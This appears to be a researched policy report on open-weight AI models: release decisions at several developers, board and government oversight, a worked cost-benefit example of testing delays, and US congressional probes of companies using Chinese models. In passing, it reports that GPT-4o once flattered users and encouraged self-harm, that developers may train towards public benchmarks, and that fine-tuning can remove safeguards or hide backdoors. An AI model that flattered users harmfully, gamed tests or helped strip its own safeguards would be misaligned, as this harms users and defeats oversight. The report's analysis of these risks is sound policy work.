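# Open-Weight AI Policy: Geopolitics, Security and the Decisions of Company Boards

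## What open-weight models are and who takes decisions about them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download and run. The weights are a very large file of numbers, trillions of them in the largest models. Training adjusts these numbers until the model gives good answers. After training, the weights and the code that runs them determine what the model does.

Companies in China, the United States and Europe publish open-weight models, and other companies build products on them, often without paying the developer. Governments and company boards have taken an interest because the best open-weight models are now only months behind the best models of any kind, and because a developer that publishes a model cannot recall it.

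Claude, from the American company Anthropic, is a closed model. Its weights stay with the developer, and everyone else sends it requests over the internet through an app or an API, which lets one company's software call another's. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is open-weight. OLMo, from the American research institute Ai2, is open-source. Ai2 publishes the training data and code along with the weights, so outsiders can study how the model was made and, with enough computing power, rebuild it. Lambert (2026), in the Harvard lecture *Open Language Models*, makes these distinctions but treats openness as a spectrum. Nvidia, for example, publishes much but not all of the data behind its Nemotron models.

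People often say "open source" when they mean open-weight. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that, of sixteen notable open releases checked, none came with the training-data information asked for by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source. The difference matters to a company that wants to know what it is building on. James Landay, who directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, argues in the institute's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026) that people who download such a model can run it but cannot see what went into it or why it behaves as it does. He calls this "open distribution".

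### From publication to use

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and put the weights on Hugging Face, an American website where developers publish models, on 4 November. Until then, the company controlled everything about the model, including what went into it. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company cut hacking data before releasing the weights.

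A developer can also widen access to a model in stages. When the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it held back the weights because the model had turned out better at finding security holes than planned, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), vetted security partners tried the model first, and wider access through the API followed. Z.ai co-wrote the framework, so this is partly the company's own account. Z.ai released the weights on 28 August.

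Then an adopter, a company that wants to build on the model, downloads the file. The developer learns very little from this. Hugging Face counts downloads, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) puts the figure for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at over three million a month. But the count does not show why people download the model, and it misses copies that they pass on elsewhere.

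Few adopters can run the largest models on machines they already have. The weights of Kimi K3, which Moonshot published in July 2026, take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). An adopter can self-host, which means running the model on servers it owns or rents, or it can pay a cloud host that has downloaded the weights and sells access to the model. Either way, requests do not go through Moonshot, so it cannot count users, block them or switch the model off.

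The developer's remaining control over a released model is its licence. A company that sells access to Kimi K3 needs a separate agreement with Moonshot once its revenue passes $20 million, and GLM-5.3's licence includes a security review for companies above $10 billion. Lambert, who lists these terms, adds that courts have tested few of them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's models were used in Chinese military work although Meta's licence forbade it. A licence probably binds a large cloud company, which has assets and a reputation to lose, but it does much less to restrain a user whom the developer cannot identify.

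Next the adopter may fine-tune the model, which means training it further on its own material. An insurer, for example, might use ten years of claims files. The developer sees none of this and has no say in the result. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning can unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards, even when the training data contains nothing harmful. An adopter that tested the model before fine-tuning therefore has to test it again afterwards.

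Distillation is a different process, in which a company trains one model on the outputs of another so that the new model gains some of the older one's abilities. The company does not need the older model's weights, so it can distil an open-weight model or, through its API, a closed one.

Last, the adopter puts the model into a product, along with any flaws it has. If the developer finds a fault, it can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it, whereas the operator of a closed model can replace it for every customer at once. By this stage, several companies may stand between the developer and the user. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) describes how Hugging Face investigated a July 2026 break-in to its own systems using Nvidia's compressed version of Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Neither Nvidia nor Hugging Face needed to tell Z.ai what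 it was doing with the model.

### Why release is final and safeguards are not

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues compare this case with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published in August of that year. If the same fault had appeared in that model, OpenAI could have taken down its own page and asked others to do the same, but existing copies would have kept working.

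Tse and colleagues point out that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back once they are public. Holding the weights back therefore preserves both options, but forgoes whatever good the release would have done in the meantime.

Even if releasing a model is irreversible, the model may not stay equally easy to get. Casper and colleagues grant that withdrawing a model from service can make it much less accessible. This should be most true of the largest models, because users who cannot afford the servers to run them depend on a host. If the big hosts dropped Kimi K3.1 Pro, most small users would lose access in practice, though well-funded ones would not.

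Safeguards come in two sorts, and both are weak once a model's weights are released. Some are separate programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers, and whoever runs the model can choose not to run them. Others, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, exist only in the weights, and further training can undo them. Casper and colleagues judge that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard and that defences can only make the work laborious. They report that thousands of modified text models with disabled safeguards are already in circulation.

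Tse and colleagues think the direct risk is largely confined to well-resourced groups, because modifying the biggest models still takes substantial computing power and expertise. They also say this offers limited reassurance, since one such group can publish its altered version for everyone else to download.

The sturdier approach, which Moonshot took with hacking, is to keep the model from learning the dangerous material at all. Researchers have had some success with this in biology, but also failures, including an attempt with gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering out such material can limit skills such as attacking computer systems, which overlap heavily with the skills needed to defend them. Even a model that never learned the material can still use a document containing it if the user supplies one.

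Closed models can be misused too. Users bypass their safeguards with prompts, and customers have overridden safeguards through the fine-tuning services that some closed developers sell. But unlike the developer of an open-weight model, a closed developer has a chance of noticing the misuse and can then respond.

### Three ways to use a Chinese model

An American insurer that wanted Kimi K3.1 Pro to summarise its claims files could use the model in three ways, which differ in who receives the files. In public debate, people often talk about companies "using Chinese AI" without distinguishing between them.

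| Arrangement | Where the claims files go | Who can cut the insurer off |
|---|---|---|
| Calling Moonshot's API | To servers that Moonshot operates, under Moonshot's terms and the laws that bind a Chinese company | Moonshot |
| Calling a copy that an American cloud company hosts | To the cloud company's servers, under its contract with the insurer; Moonshot receives nothing | The cloud company |
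| Self-hosting | Nowhere beyond the servers that the insurer owns or rents | Nobody, if it owns the servers; otherwise the firm that rents them out |

The worry that a Chinese company, or the Chinese state through it, might read an American company's data applies to the first arrangement. Weights are only numbers and cannot send data, but the software around them can, which is a reason to check that software, particularly if it lets the model browse the web or send messages by itself. A company that self-hosts with ordinary care keeps its files under its own control, and for many companies with sensitive data this is the main attraction of open weights.

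Changing the host changes where the data goes but not how the model behaves, because the weights are the same in all three cases. If Kimi K3.1 Pro writes insecure code, slants its answers on some subject or contains a backdoor (hidden behaviour that appears only on a particular trigger), it will have the same problem on a server in Virginia as on one in Beijing. Much confusion comes from treating an answer to worries about the data as an answer to worries about the model, or the reverse.

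### Who makes the leading models and how far they trail

Most of the strongest open-weight models are now Chinese. Lambert's timeline of key releases starts in 2023 with two models from Meta and two from the French company Mistral. Its four entries for 2026, up to October, all come from the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot. The other large Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes Qwen), MiniMax and Meituan. The American companies OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Meta publish the weights of some of their models. On 1 December 2026 Amazon released Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model so far.

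How far open-weight models trail closed ones depends on how the gap is measured. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched each open-weight model's score on an index. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, designed the index to compare models released years apart. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points, was level with a model that Anthropic had released 93 days earlier. Ergo, with 323, was 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368.

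This kind of lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out, and the other 29 days of its lag accumulated afterwards. Ergo was two days old when the lag was measured, so nearly all of its lag dated from its release. Raschka also notes that the closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, which would make the true lag longer.

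Other measures give similar results. Epoch AI, a research group, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index, and Mozilla estimates about 4.4 months from data on how long a task a model can complete. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across seventeen benchmarks, found a larger gap on some tests. Open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on tests with secret questions. This suggests that some developers may train towards the public tests, knowingly or not. These figures are older than Raschka's, and the gap may have closed since. Even so, an adopter with unusual work should probably expect a lag of more than three months, and should try the model on that work before relying on any index. The lag on a single skill, such as hacking, can also differ from the general one.

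### Two decisions and who can overrule them

A developer's executives normally decide whether to publish a model's weights. Its board or a government can overrule them, but that power mostly ends once the weights are published. In 2026 the US Commerce Department used an export-control order to make Anthropic take two closed models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, fully offline. Such an order can work while the weights are only on servers the developer controls. If Anthropic had published the weights a day earlier, the same order could have shut down Anthropic's own service and little else.

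The adopter decides whether to build on someone else's model. Here too, the board can overrule the executives, and a government can forbid its suppliers, or everyone, to use a model. Other companies may also be able to cut off access, depending on how the model is hosted. A developer can close an API account whenever its terms allow, and a cloud host can drop a model from its list. An adopter that runs the model on its own servers is bound only by the licence and the law.

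A company that adopts a model can also replace it later, as long as another is available. Switching costs money because the company has to repeat its fine-tuning and testing and perhaps rebuild parts of the product. The cost rises the more deeply the model is built in.

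## How release decisions reached executives, boards and governments

Research teams once made most decisions about whether to publish a model's weights. Chief executives now make these decisions, often in public, and governments try to influence them. The role of boards is harder to establish. The best evidence comes from OpenAI, where a committee of directors can halt a release, but it does not include a board vote on whether to publish a particular model's weights.

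### OpenAI, from GPT-2 to gpt-oss

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write plausible news stories. It published only a small version at first because it feared people would use the full one to mass-produce fake news and spam. It then released larger versions in stages and published the full weights in November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. The company had no AI service to sell at the time, so the debate was about misuse and how scientists should share their results.

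On 1 October 2022, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, emailed the board about open-source strategy and promised more discussion at the next board meeting. Willison (2026) reproduces the email, which came out in the court case *Musk v. Altman*. Altman wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that would run on consumer hardware, before Stability AI or another competitor did. He expected the release to discourage others from publishing similar models and make it harder for new ventures to raise money. The email is the most direct evidence that a chief executive took an open-weight plan to a board, but it does not show that a decision was made. OpenAI did not publish another open language model until 2025.

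The situation changed in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a reasoning model that was cheap to run and nearly as good as the best closed ones. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the chip maker Nvidia then suffered the largest one-day loss in US stock market history. Shortly afterwards, a Reddit user asked Altman about releasing weights. Altman replied, in a comment that Willison quotes, that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history", that not everyone at the company agreed, and that releasing weights was not its highest priority. By the end of March, however, he had announced an open model, the company's first since GPT-2 (Fortune, 2025).

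OpenAI planned to publish its open-weight model in mid-July. On 11 July Altman postponed the release for more safety tests, explaining that once weights are out, "they can't be pulled back" (Gizmodo, 2025). *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (The Decoder, 2025) quotes Aidan Clark, who led the research, making the same point: "This one can't be deprecated." OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and a smaller model on 5 August, after a delay of about three weeks.

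OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the grounds for releasing the models. To simulate an attacker, OpenAI's staff fine-tuned the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology, chemistry and hacking, to see whether it would reach the level that OpenAI calls "High". In biology and chemistry, this means giving real help to someone with only basic training who wants to make a known weapon. The company's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of its own leaders, reviewed the results and concluded that the model fell short. OpenAI also found that on most of the biology tests some existing open model already came close to the altered gpt-oss, so the release would add little to what an attacker could already download.

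METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's methods before the release. It made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. OpenAI would consider only changes it could make within fourteen working days. METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea, and OpenAI did not ask it to consider the route that worries Tse and colleagues, in which a better-funded group, such as a biology start-up, retrains the model heavily and publishes the result. OpenAI also declined to tell METR its exact thresholds for "High".

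OpenAI gave up less than it might seem by releasing gpt-oss-120b. The model performed almost as well as o4-mini, one of the company's smaller paid models, but Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, pointed out that OpenAI kept its most valuable technology to itself.

### Meta turns towards models it can sell

Meta began releasing its Llama models in 2023, and Mark Zuckerberg, its founder and chief executive, defended the policy personally. In July 2024 he wrote a public letter, "Open Source AI is the Path Forward". Quartz contrasts it with a memo from a year later that did not mention open source. Meta makes its money from advertising, so giving its models away lost it few sales while it had no plans to sell access to them.

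Those plans changed in 2025. In July, leading members of Meta's new Superintelligence Lab discussed abandoning Behemoth, an open model that had disappointed in internal tests, and building a closed one instead, according to New York Times reporting relayed in BusinessGhana's *Meta built its AI reputation on openness*. Zuckerberg would have had to approve the change, and a spokesperson said Meta's position on open source had not changed. In December, Bloomberg's *Inside Meta’s Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* (2025) reported that Zuckerberg was involved in the lab's daily work and had shifted its focus to a model that Meta would charge for and might keep closed.

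Meta cited safety when it launched Muse Spark in 2026 without publishing the weights. Alexandr Wang, its AI chief, said that the model "in its current form is not suitable for open sourcing". Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* adds that before Meta applied safeguards, the model had crossed the company's "high risk" threshold for chemistry and biology. That is a good reason to withhold the weights of a model that is safe only with its safeguards on, since users can strip them out. But Meta had been working towards a paid model for months before anyone tested Muse Spark for these risks, and the commercial reason would probably have been enough by itself. The safety explanation will be easier to judge when Meta has a strong model that passes the tests and must decide whether to release it.

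MediaPost's *Meta Hybrid Superintelligence Could Shift To Mostly Closed AI Models* describes Wang as the person who drives AI decisions at Meta, while Bloomberg's account names Zuckerberg. Both could be right, since Wang reports to Zuckerberg.

### Z.ai opens its models and Alibaba argues about them

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, moved in the opposite direction. Its flagship model was closed in 2024. In ChinaTalk's interview *The Z.ai Playbook*, product director Li Zixuan says DeepSeek's R1 made the company realize that it could become famous by publishing a model and still earn money from its API and other deals. Li also gives a reason particular to Chinese companies, which is that American businesses want their data stored in the United States and will not send it to a Chinese API. Z.ai could therefore reach them only by letting them, or an American host, run the model. Li says "we" throughout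 the interview and does not specify who made the decision.

Baidu, the Chinese search company, also switched from closed to open models in June 2025, when it published its Ernie 4.5 models. Its chief executive had been one of China's most prominent defenders of closed models. Meinhardt and colleagues attributed the reversal to competitive pressure from permissively licensed rivals, which were winning over developers.

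Open release was already Alibaba's policy, but it had begun to conflict with the company's efforts to earn money from its models. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) cites Chinese press reports of a disagreement in January 2026 between technical staff, who wanted to release the weights of the company's Qwen models in full, and managers, who cared more about revenue from the API. Alibaba was already holding back one of its best models, Qwen 3 Max, to sell through the API.

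Lin Junyang, Qwen's technical lead and a leading advocate of open release, resigned in early March. A person familiar with Alibaba's strategy told the Financial Times that Lin's team had been "too focused on benchmark rankings and open source", which did nothing for the cloud business. The article, *China's Alibaba shifts towards revenue over open-source AI*, also reports that senior managers had pressed Lin about the cost of training models to give away, especially after competitors' models overtook Qwen at coding. Open weights may not have been the main reason he resigned. Yicai Global's *Qwen AI Head's Departure Is Linked to Intense Internal Race, Insider Says* attributes the resignation to Alibaba's practice of having teams compete on the same project, and Lin gave no reason in public.

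Cheung and Wang write that the dispute may have contributed to the departure of the other senior figure, Zhou Jingren, as chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud, but he stayed at Alibaba. On 5 March the group's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told staff in a memo published by VentureBeat (2026) that Zhou would continue to lead the laboratory that houses Qwen. A few weeks later the Financial Times described Zhou as in control of Alibaba's AI work. The managers seem to have won most of the argument.

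Wu's message also promised that Alibaba would keep its open-source strategy. By about April, the company was releasing a series of closed models and reserving its best models for cloud customers, while planning to publish advanced models in some areas. This is consistent with the promise if "open-source strategy" means continuing to publish some good models, but it is not what the technical staff had asked for.

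The managers may have been right, but they were acting on a forecast, and their case was less obvious than it sounds. Most of Alibaba's AI cloud revenue came from renting out chips, and customers who download a free model still need chips to run it. Amazon, also a large cloud company, can earn money the same way. Selling access to models brought Alibaba little revenue and thin margins, although Wu expected it to grow. CnTechPost's *Alibaba CEO reaffirms open-source AI strategy after exec departures* (2026) reported in March that the company was still trying to work out how much open release affected its API sales.

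### How far boards are involved

Under the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's published policy on models that might cause severe harm, the company's Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects it, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. Publishing the weights of an existing model can trigger a new review, and the tests for such a release should include fine-tuning.

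Fortune (2025) reported that the committee has four members and can halt a release it considers unsafe. Its position strengthened in October 2025, when OpenAI converted its business into a different kind of company, controlled by its nonprofit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change on conditions, one of which is that directors making safety and security decisions must consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests.

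That condition could matter a lot for open weights, because publishing them is both a safety and a commercial decision. If the directors class it as a safety decision, they may not count lost API sales against it, or the benefit of undercutting a competitor in its favour. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, notes that OpenAI has never publicly explained how it separates safety decisions from commercial ones.

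The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its requests for more information had delayed others, and that nobody had objected. It is unclear from his testimony whether gpt-oss was one of these models. Not For Private Gain welcomes the testimony but doubts that the committee can supervise a company of OpenAI's size. The committee's members are part-time, there is no public sign that it has its own staff, and in September 2026 every member of the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board.

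In August 2026 OpenAI slowed work on its next model after finding that the model's hacking ability had reached a critical level. The company has not said who made that decision, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*.

Elsewhere there is little evidence that boards took part in release decisions. The accounts of Meta, Z.ai and Alibaba mention chief executives, a head of AI, a product director and some unnamed managers, but none shows a board approving or blocking a release. The boards may have discussed these decisions without leaving a public record, since companies rarely publish board minutes. At Meta, board involvement might have made little difference, because Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes. The common claim that open weights have become a matter for boards is therefore better supported as advice than as a description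 of how developers behave.

### Governments take an interest

In his October 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden told the US Commerce Department to study models with widely available weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency within the department, invited public comments and published its report in July 2024. The NTIA advised against restricting open weights for the time being, and recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence on the risks and be ready to act if they grew.

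The report's chapter on foreign affairs, NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations*, treats open weights mainly as something Americans make and other countries receive. NTIA feared that "countries of concern" would build on American models and spend the money they saved on other things. Their armed forces and intelligence services could use the models out of the developers' sight, and they would need fewer of the advanced chips the United States was trying to keep from them. NTIA also worried about what would happen if only some countries banned open weights. The stricter countries would have to block foreign websites, which would divide the internet, and they might end up setting the standards for everyone.

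The benefits NTIA listed are nearly the reverse of the risks. Countries that could use a good American model for free might not build their own or turn to a rival's. The United States would then have more influence over how the world uses AI, and closer ties with allies and developing countries. NTIA hoped the models would also spread democratic values but acknowledged that they might not.

NTIA said it could not tell how much open weights added to what foreign militaries could already do. In one of its examples, OpenAI reported cutting off state-linked hackers who were using its models, which it could not have done if they had been running the weights on their own machines. But NTIA observed that those hackers had been using closed models, which suggests that adversaries may do so even when open ones are available.

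The list's larger weakness is its age. In 2024, NTIA wrote that many American open models were more advanced than most closed models made elsewhere. It expected wide adoption to bring influence, but that influence goes to the country whose models people adopt, which may no longer be the United States. Meinhardt and colleagues report that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads from Hugging Face between August 2024 and August 2025, and American developers for 15.8%.

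The Trump administration gave more weight to the benefits of open models. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 argued that they help start-ups, researchers and companies with sensitive data, and that it was important for America to have leading open models because they could become worldwide standards. The plan promised to widen access to computing power for start-ups and academics and to encourage small businesses to adopt open models. It left developers to decide whether to publish their models.

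Neither administration made developers ask permission before publishing weights. Even the export rule of January 2025, which the government withdrew before it took effect, did not restrict published weights. Chinese officials have gone a little further, meeting privately with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on the most advanced models, according to Cheung and Wang. So far, governments have influenced release decisions mainly through developers' expectations of future government action.

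### Why the decision goes to the top

A company can normally leave a product launch to the people who built the product, but it cannot take back published weights, and competitors can sell the model too. Li says that customers often ask why they should pay Z.ai for a model they could run themselves, and the company has had to offer faster service, added features such as search, and a subscription for programmers. A research team has no authority to give up revenue on that scale.

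Some of the users affected are governments. Consensus Drift used an index from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, to examine national language-model projects outside the United States and China. Twenty-three of the projects had disclosed building on open weights, some on more than one model. Llama accounted for 14 of the 36 uses, in countries including Saudi Arabia, Greece and Chile. These governments can keep the Llama models they have, but if Meta stops publishing its best models, they will have to find another supplier for the next version or train their own, so ministers are likely to contact a chief executive who closes a model line.

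A careless release can create legal problems as well as technical ones. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second safety policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to match California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI faces penalties in California if it breaks this policy, and that the policy applies largely to models the company has released to outsiders.

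### What six months of waiting is worth

Suppose a developer has finished a model and can either publish the weights today or test it for another six months. The figures here are invented. Waiting costs $5 million in lost business. The tests have a 10% chance of revealing a hazard that the developer could fix cheaply before release, but that would cost $200 million if it came to light afterward. Waiting therefore avoids an expected loss of $20 million (10% of $200 million) and leaves the developer $15 million better off on average.

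It will not usually feel that way, because nine times out of ten the developer will spend the $5 million and find nothing, and somebody will ask why it waited.

The general rule is to wait if *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the chance that testing reveals a hazard, *L* is the loss the hazard would cause after release, and *C* is the cost of waiting. With the other figures unchanged, the answer changes from waiting to releasing if *p* falls below 2.5%, *L* falls below $50 million or *C* rises above $20 million. Several ordinary circumstances could change the answer in this way.

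| What changes | Cost of waiting | Expected loss averted | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $5 million | $20 million | Wait |
| The tests have only a 2% chance of revealing the hazard | $5 million | $4 million | Publish now |
| A competitor is about to publish, so delay costs more | $25 million | $20 million | Publish now |
| 80% of the harm would happen anyway, through a model already public | $5 million | $4 million | Publish now |
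| The model is closed, and withdrawing it would limit the loss to $20 million | $5 million | $2 million | Launch now |
| The developer would bear only a tenth of the loss | $5 million | $2 million for the developer, $20 million for everyone | Publish now for the developer, wait for everyone |

The hazard is the same and equally likely with the closed model, but the developer can sensibly launch at once because it can withdraw the model if something goes wrong, which it could not do after releasing the weights.

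OpenAI's finding that gpt-oss added little to existing models is an example of the argument in the fourth row. The argument is fair, but any developer can make it by pointing to the others, and overall risk can rise gradually as each one does. OpenAI seems to have recognized this danger, because its framework lets it relax a safeguard in response to a competitor's dangerous release only if doing so does not meaningfully increase overall risk, OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change, and its own safeguards remain stronger than the competitor's.

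In the last row, the developer's interest conflicts with the public's. An executive who looks only at the company's accounts will publish, even if the calculations are more accurate. Someone has to make the company take the other $180 million into account, whether through liability, regulation or a board committee with instructions like those the attorneys general gave OpenAI's committee.

The example also assumes that the developer can fix whatever it finds. If it can't, it has to abandon the release and lose its value. If the release is worth $160 million, finding the hazard in time would save only $40 million. A 10% chance of saving that is worth $4 million, so the developer itself would be better off financially if it published without looking. The incentive not to look is strongest for the models that a company most wants to release.

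A developer with good reason to delay a release may not need to wait six months. If the first two months of testing had a 9% chance of revealing the hazard and the next four added only one percentage point, the developer should stop after two. Those two months would avert an expected $18 million in harm for about $1.7 million, while the next four would avert $2 million for $3.3 million. By this reasoning, OpenAI's three weeks in 2025 may have been long enough, but that depends on what a longer search would have found, and METR had to leave out any test that would have taken more than fourteen working days.

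## The case that Chinese open-weight models are a supply-chain threat

Several senior Republicans in Congress regard Chinese open-weight models as a danger to the American software supply chain, the components from other companies that go into a product. They often compare the models with telephone-network equipment from two Chinese companies, Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned in 2012 that the equipment threatened American networks, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) recounts this history in the foreword to *Beijing's AI Playbook*, published with the House Select Committee on China on 20 November. The two chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, expect models to be harder to remove than the equipment, because people can adapt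 them, rename them and build them into other products without disclosing their origin.

In its strongest form the argument has five premises:

1. American companies are coming to depend on Chinese models.
2. The models may contain hidden flaws, or biases that the Chinese state requires.
3. Audits cannot rule this out.
4. Wide use gives Beijing influence over technical standards and over companies that need the next version.
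5. Chinese developers took some of the models' abilities from American companies.

Senator Tom Cotton (2026), who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, made most of this argument in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 29 July. Cotton asked for strict export controls on advanced chips and the machines that make them, so that Chinese developers fall behind and can serve fewer customers. The Department of War already bars its agencies and contractors from using DeepSeek, and Cotton wanted to extend that ban to more Chinese models and to contractors across the government. He also proposed supporting American open models, so he does not oppose open weights themselves. The ban would not apply to companies that do no government work.

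On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced American chips remotely. The House Select Committee on China welcomed the rule in *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

### What the House committees asked three companies

Garbarino and Moolenaar opened their investigation on 29 April 2026 with letters to Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, had said publicly that the company used Alibaba's Qwen because it was "fast and cheap". Anysphere had released a coding model, Composer 2, without saying which model it was built on. Within hours an outside developer found an identifier showing that the base model was Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and an Anysphere co-founder conceded that not naming it had been "a miss".

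The food-delivery company DoorDash received a letter on 31 July. Its co-founder Andy Fang had announced that the company's code-review system sent hard tasks to an American model and easier ones to Kimi K2.6. DoorDash said the combination cost less than its previous all-Anthropic arrangement and did better on DashBench, an internal test.

In their letter to Airbnb, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) make different requests from those in their letters to Anysphere and DoorDash.

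| Subject | Airbnb | Anysphere | DoorDash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Every Chinese model in use, on trial or under evaluation, with its purpose and hosting | Why it chose Kimi K2.5, and which alternatives it considered | Every Chinese model evaluated or used since January 2025, with its source and a digital fingerprint of the file |
| Data | Where data goes when Airbnb uses an API; how much customer data Chinese models have processed, by month | The full path of users' code and prompts, and every company that handles them | How it hosts each model; monthly usage and costs |
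| Testing | Security tests and audits for backdoors, or any discussion of not auditing | Security tests and audits, or the reasons for having none | Security tests by type, and how it dealt with each risk it did not test for; DashBench's methods and results |
| Decisions | Analyses, board presentations and executive briefings comparing Chinese models with others; assessments of the training data's origin | Communications, including those of board members, about when to disclose the model's origin | Risk assessments and approvals; when it learned of the allegations against Moonshot and who decided whether to continue |
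| Outside parties | Communications with Chinese developers and their intermediaries | Any dealings with Chinese entities; contracts with hosts and cloud companies | Its rules for checking outside developers |
| Next steps | No separate request | Steps to keep data out of China, check models for tampering, tell customers each model's origin and meet federal security rules | Plans for replacing each model |

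Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash each had two weeks to produce the documents and three weeks to send staff for a briefing, though the requests were not subpoenas.

The chairmen had softened their criticism by July. They had told Airbnb that American companies using Chinese models were importing "an architecture designed to serve the Chinese state", but they told DoorDash that such models can be cheaper and easier to customise, and that running them on a company's own systems may reduce some risks. They also added questions about replacing a model and about who inside the company had decided to keep it. It is less clear what they wanted from the government, because their letter calls for a federal approach that would "scrutinize" companies' reliance on Chinese models, while the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026) quotes the word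 as "reduce".

*House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026) first reported the letters. Neither Airbnb nor Anysphere immediately responded to Jones. By the end of July, the chairmen described "productive discussions" with both companies, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026). All three companies eventually supplied documents and briefed the committees' staff.

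Airbnb told the committees that it runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), one model powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had tried models from at least six Chinese developers and deployed 25 model families on which it had spent $5,000 or more in computing and running costs. Both companies said they had paid the Chinese developers nothing. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), based on roughly the first twenty of the committees' report's fifty pages, found no allegation in those pages that Airbnb, DoorDash or Cursor had broken the law.

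The committees made twelve recommendations, including an American open-weight initiative, a standard for recording where models come from, and an "AI bill of materials" that would list for buyers the models inside a product (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The committees would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, but not from uses such as Airbnb's customer service.

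### How much American companies depend on Chinese models

In his letter, Cotton cites the most quoted figure on adoption, that nearly 80% of American start-ups build on Chinese models. The figure comes from Martin Casado, a partner at the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who in August 2025 estimated an 80% chance that entrepreneurs pitching to the firm were using a Chinese open-source model. His estimate was not based on a count. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the commission that advises Congress on economic and security relations with China, called the number "a rough estimate" but applied it to American start-ups in general. Cotton then cited the paper as a report that "estimates" the figure.

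Casado is well placed to guess. He runs the firm's $1.25 billion infrastructure fund and led its investment in Cursor, according to 20VC's *Martin Casado on Anthropic vs OpenAI* (2025). But start-ups that pitch to such a fund are probably much keener on AI than start-ups generally. It is also unclear whether he meant 80% of all the start-ups that pitch or only of those that use open models. If, hypothetically, a quarter used open models, 80% of that quarter would be 20% of the total.

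The committees told Anysphere that Chinese models' share of the world's AI workloads had reportedly risen from 1% in late 2024 to 30% a year later. This figure deserves as much caution as the previous one, because its source was a post on Medium, a blogging site.

Download counts are better evidence because they have been measured. Bot Mutiny reports the committees' finding that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading website for open models over the preceding year. That is far above the 17.1% that Meinhardt and colleagues found for the year to August 2025, though the two counts may use different methods. Luong found that seven of the ten most downloaded models in late 2025 were Chinese, and that developers had published over 100,000 models derived from Qwen.

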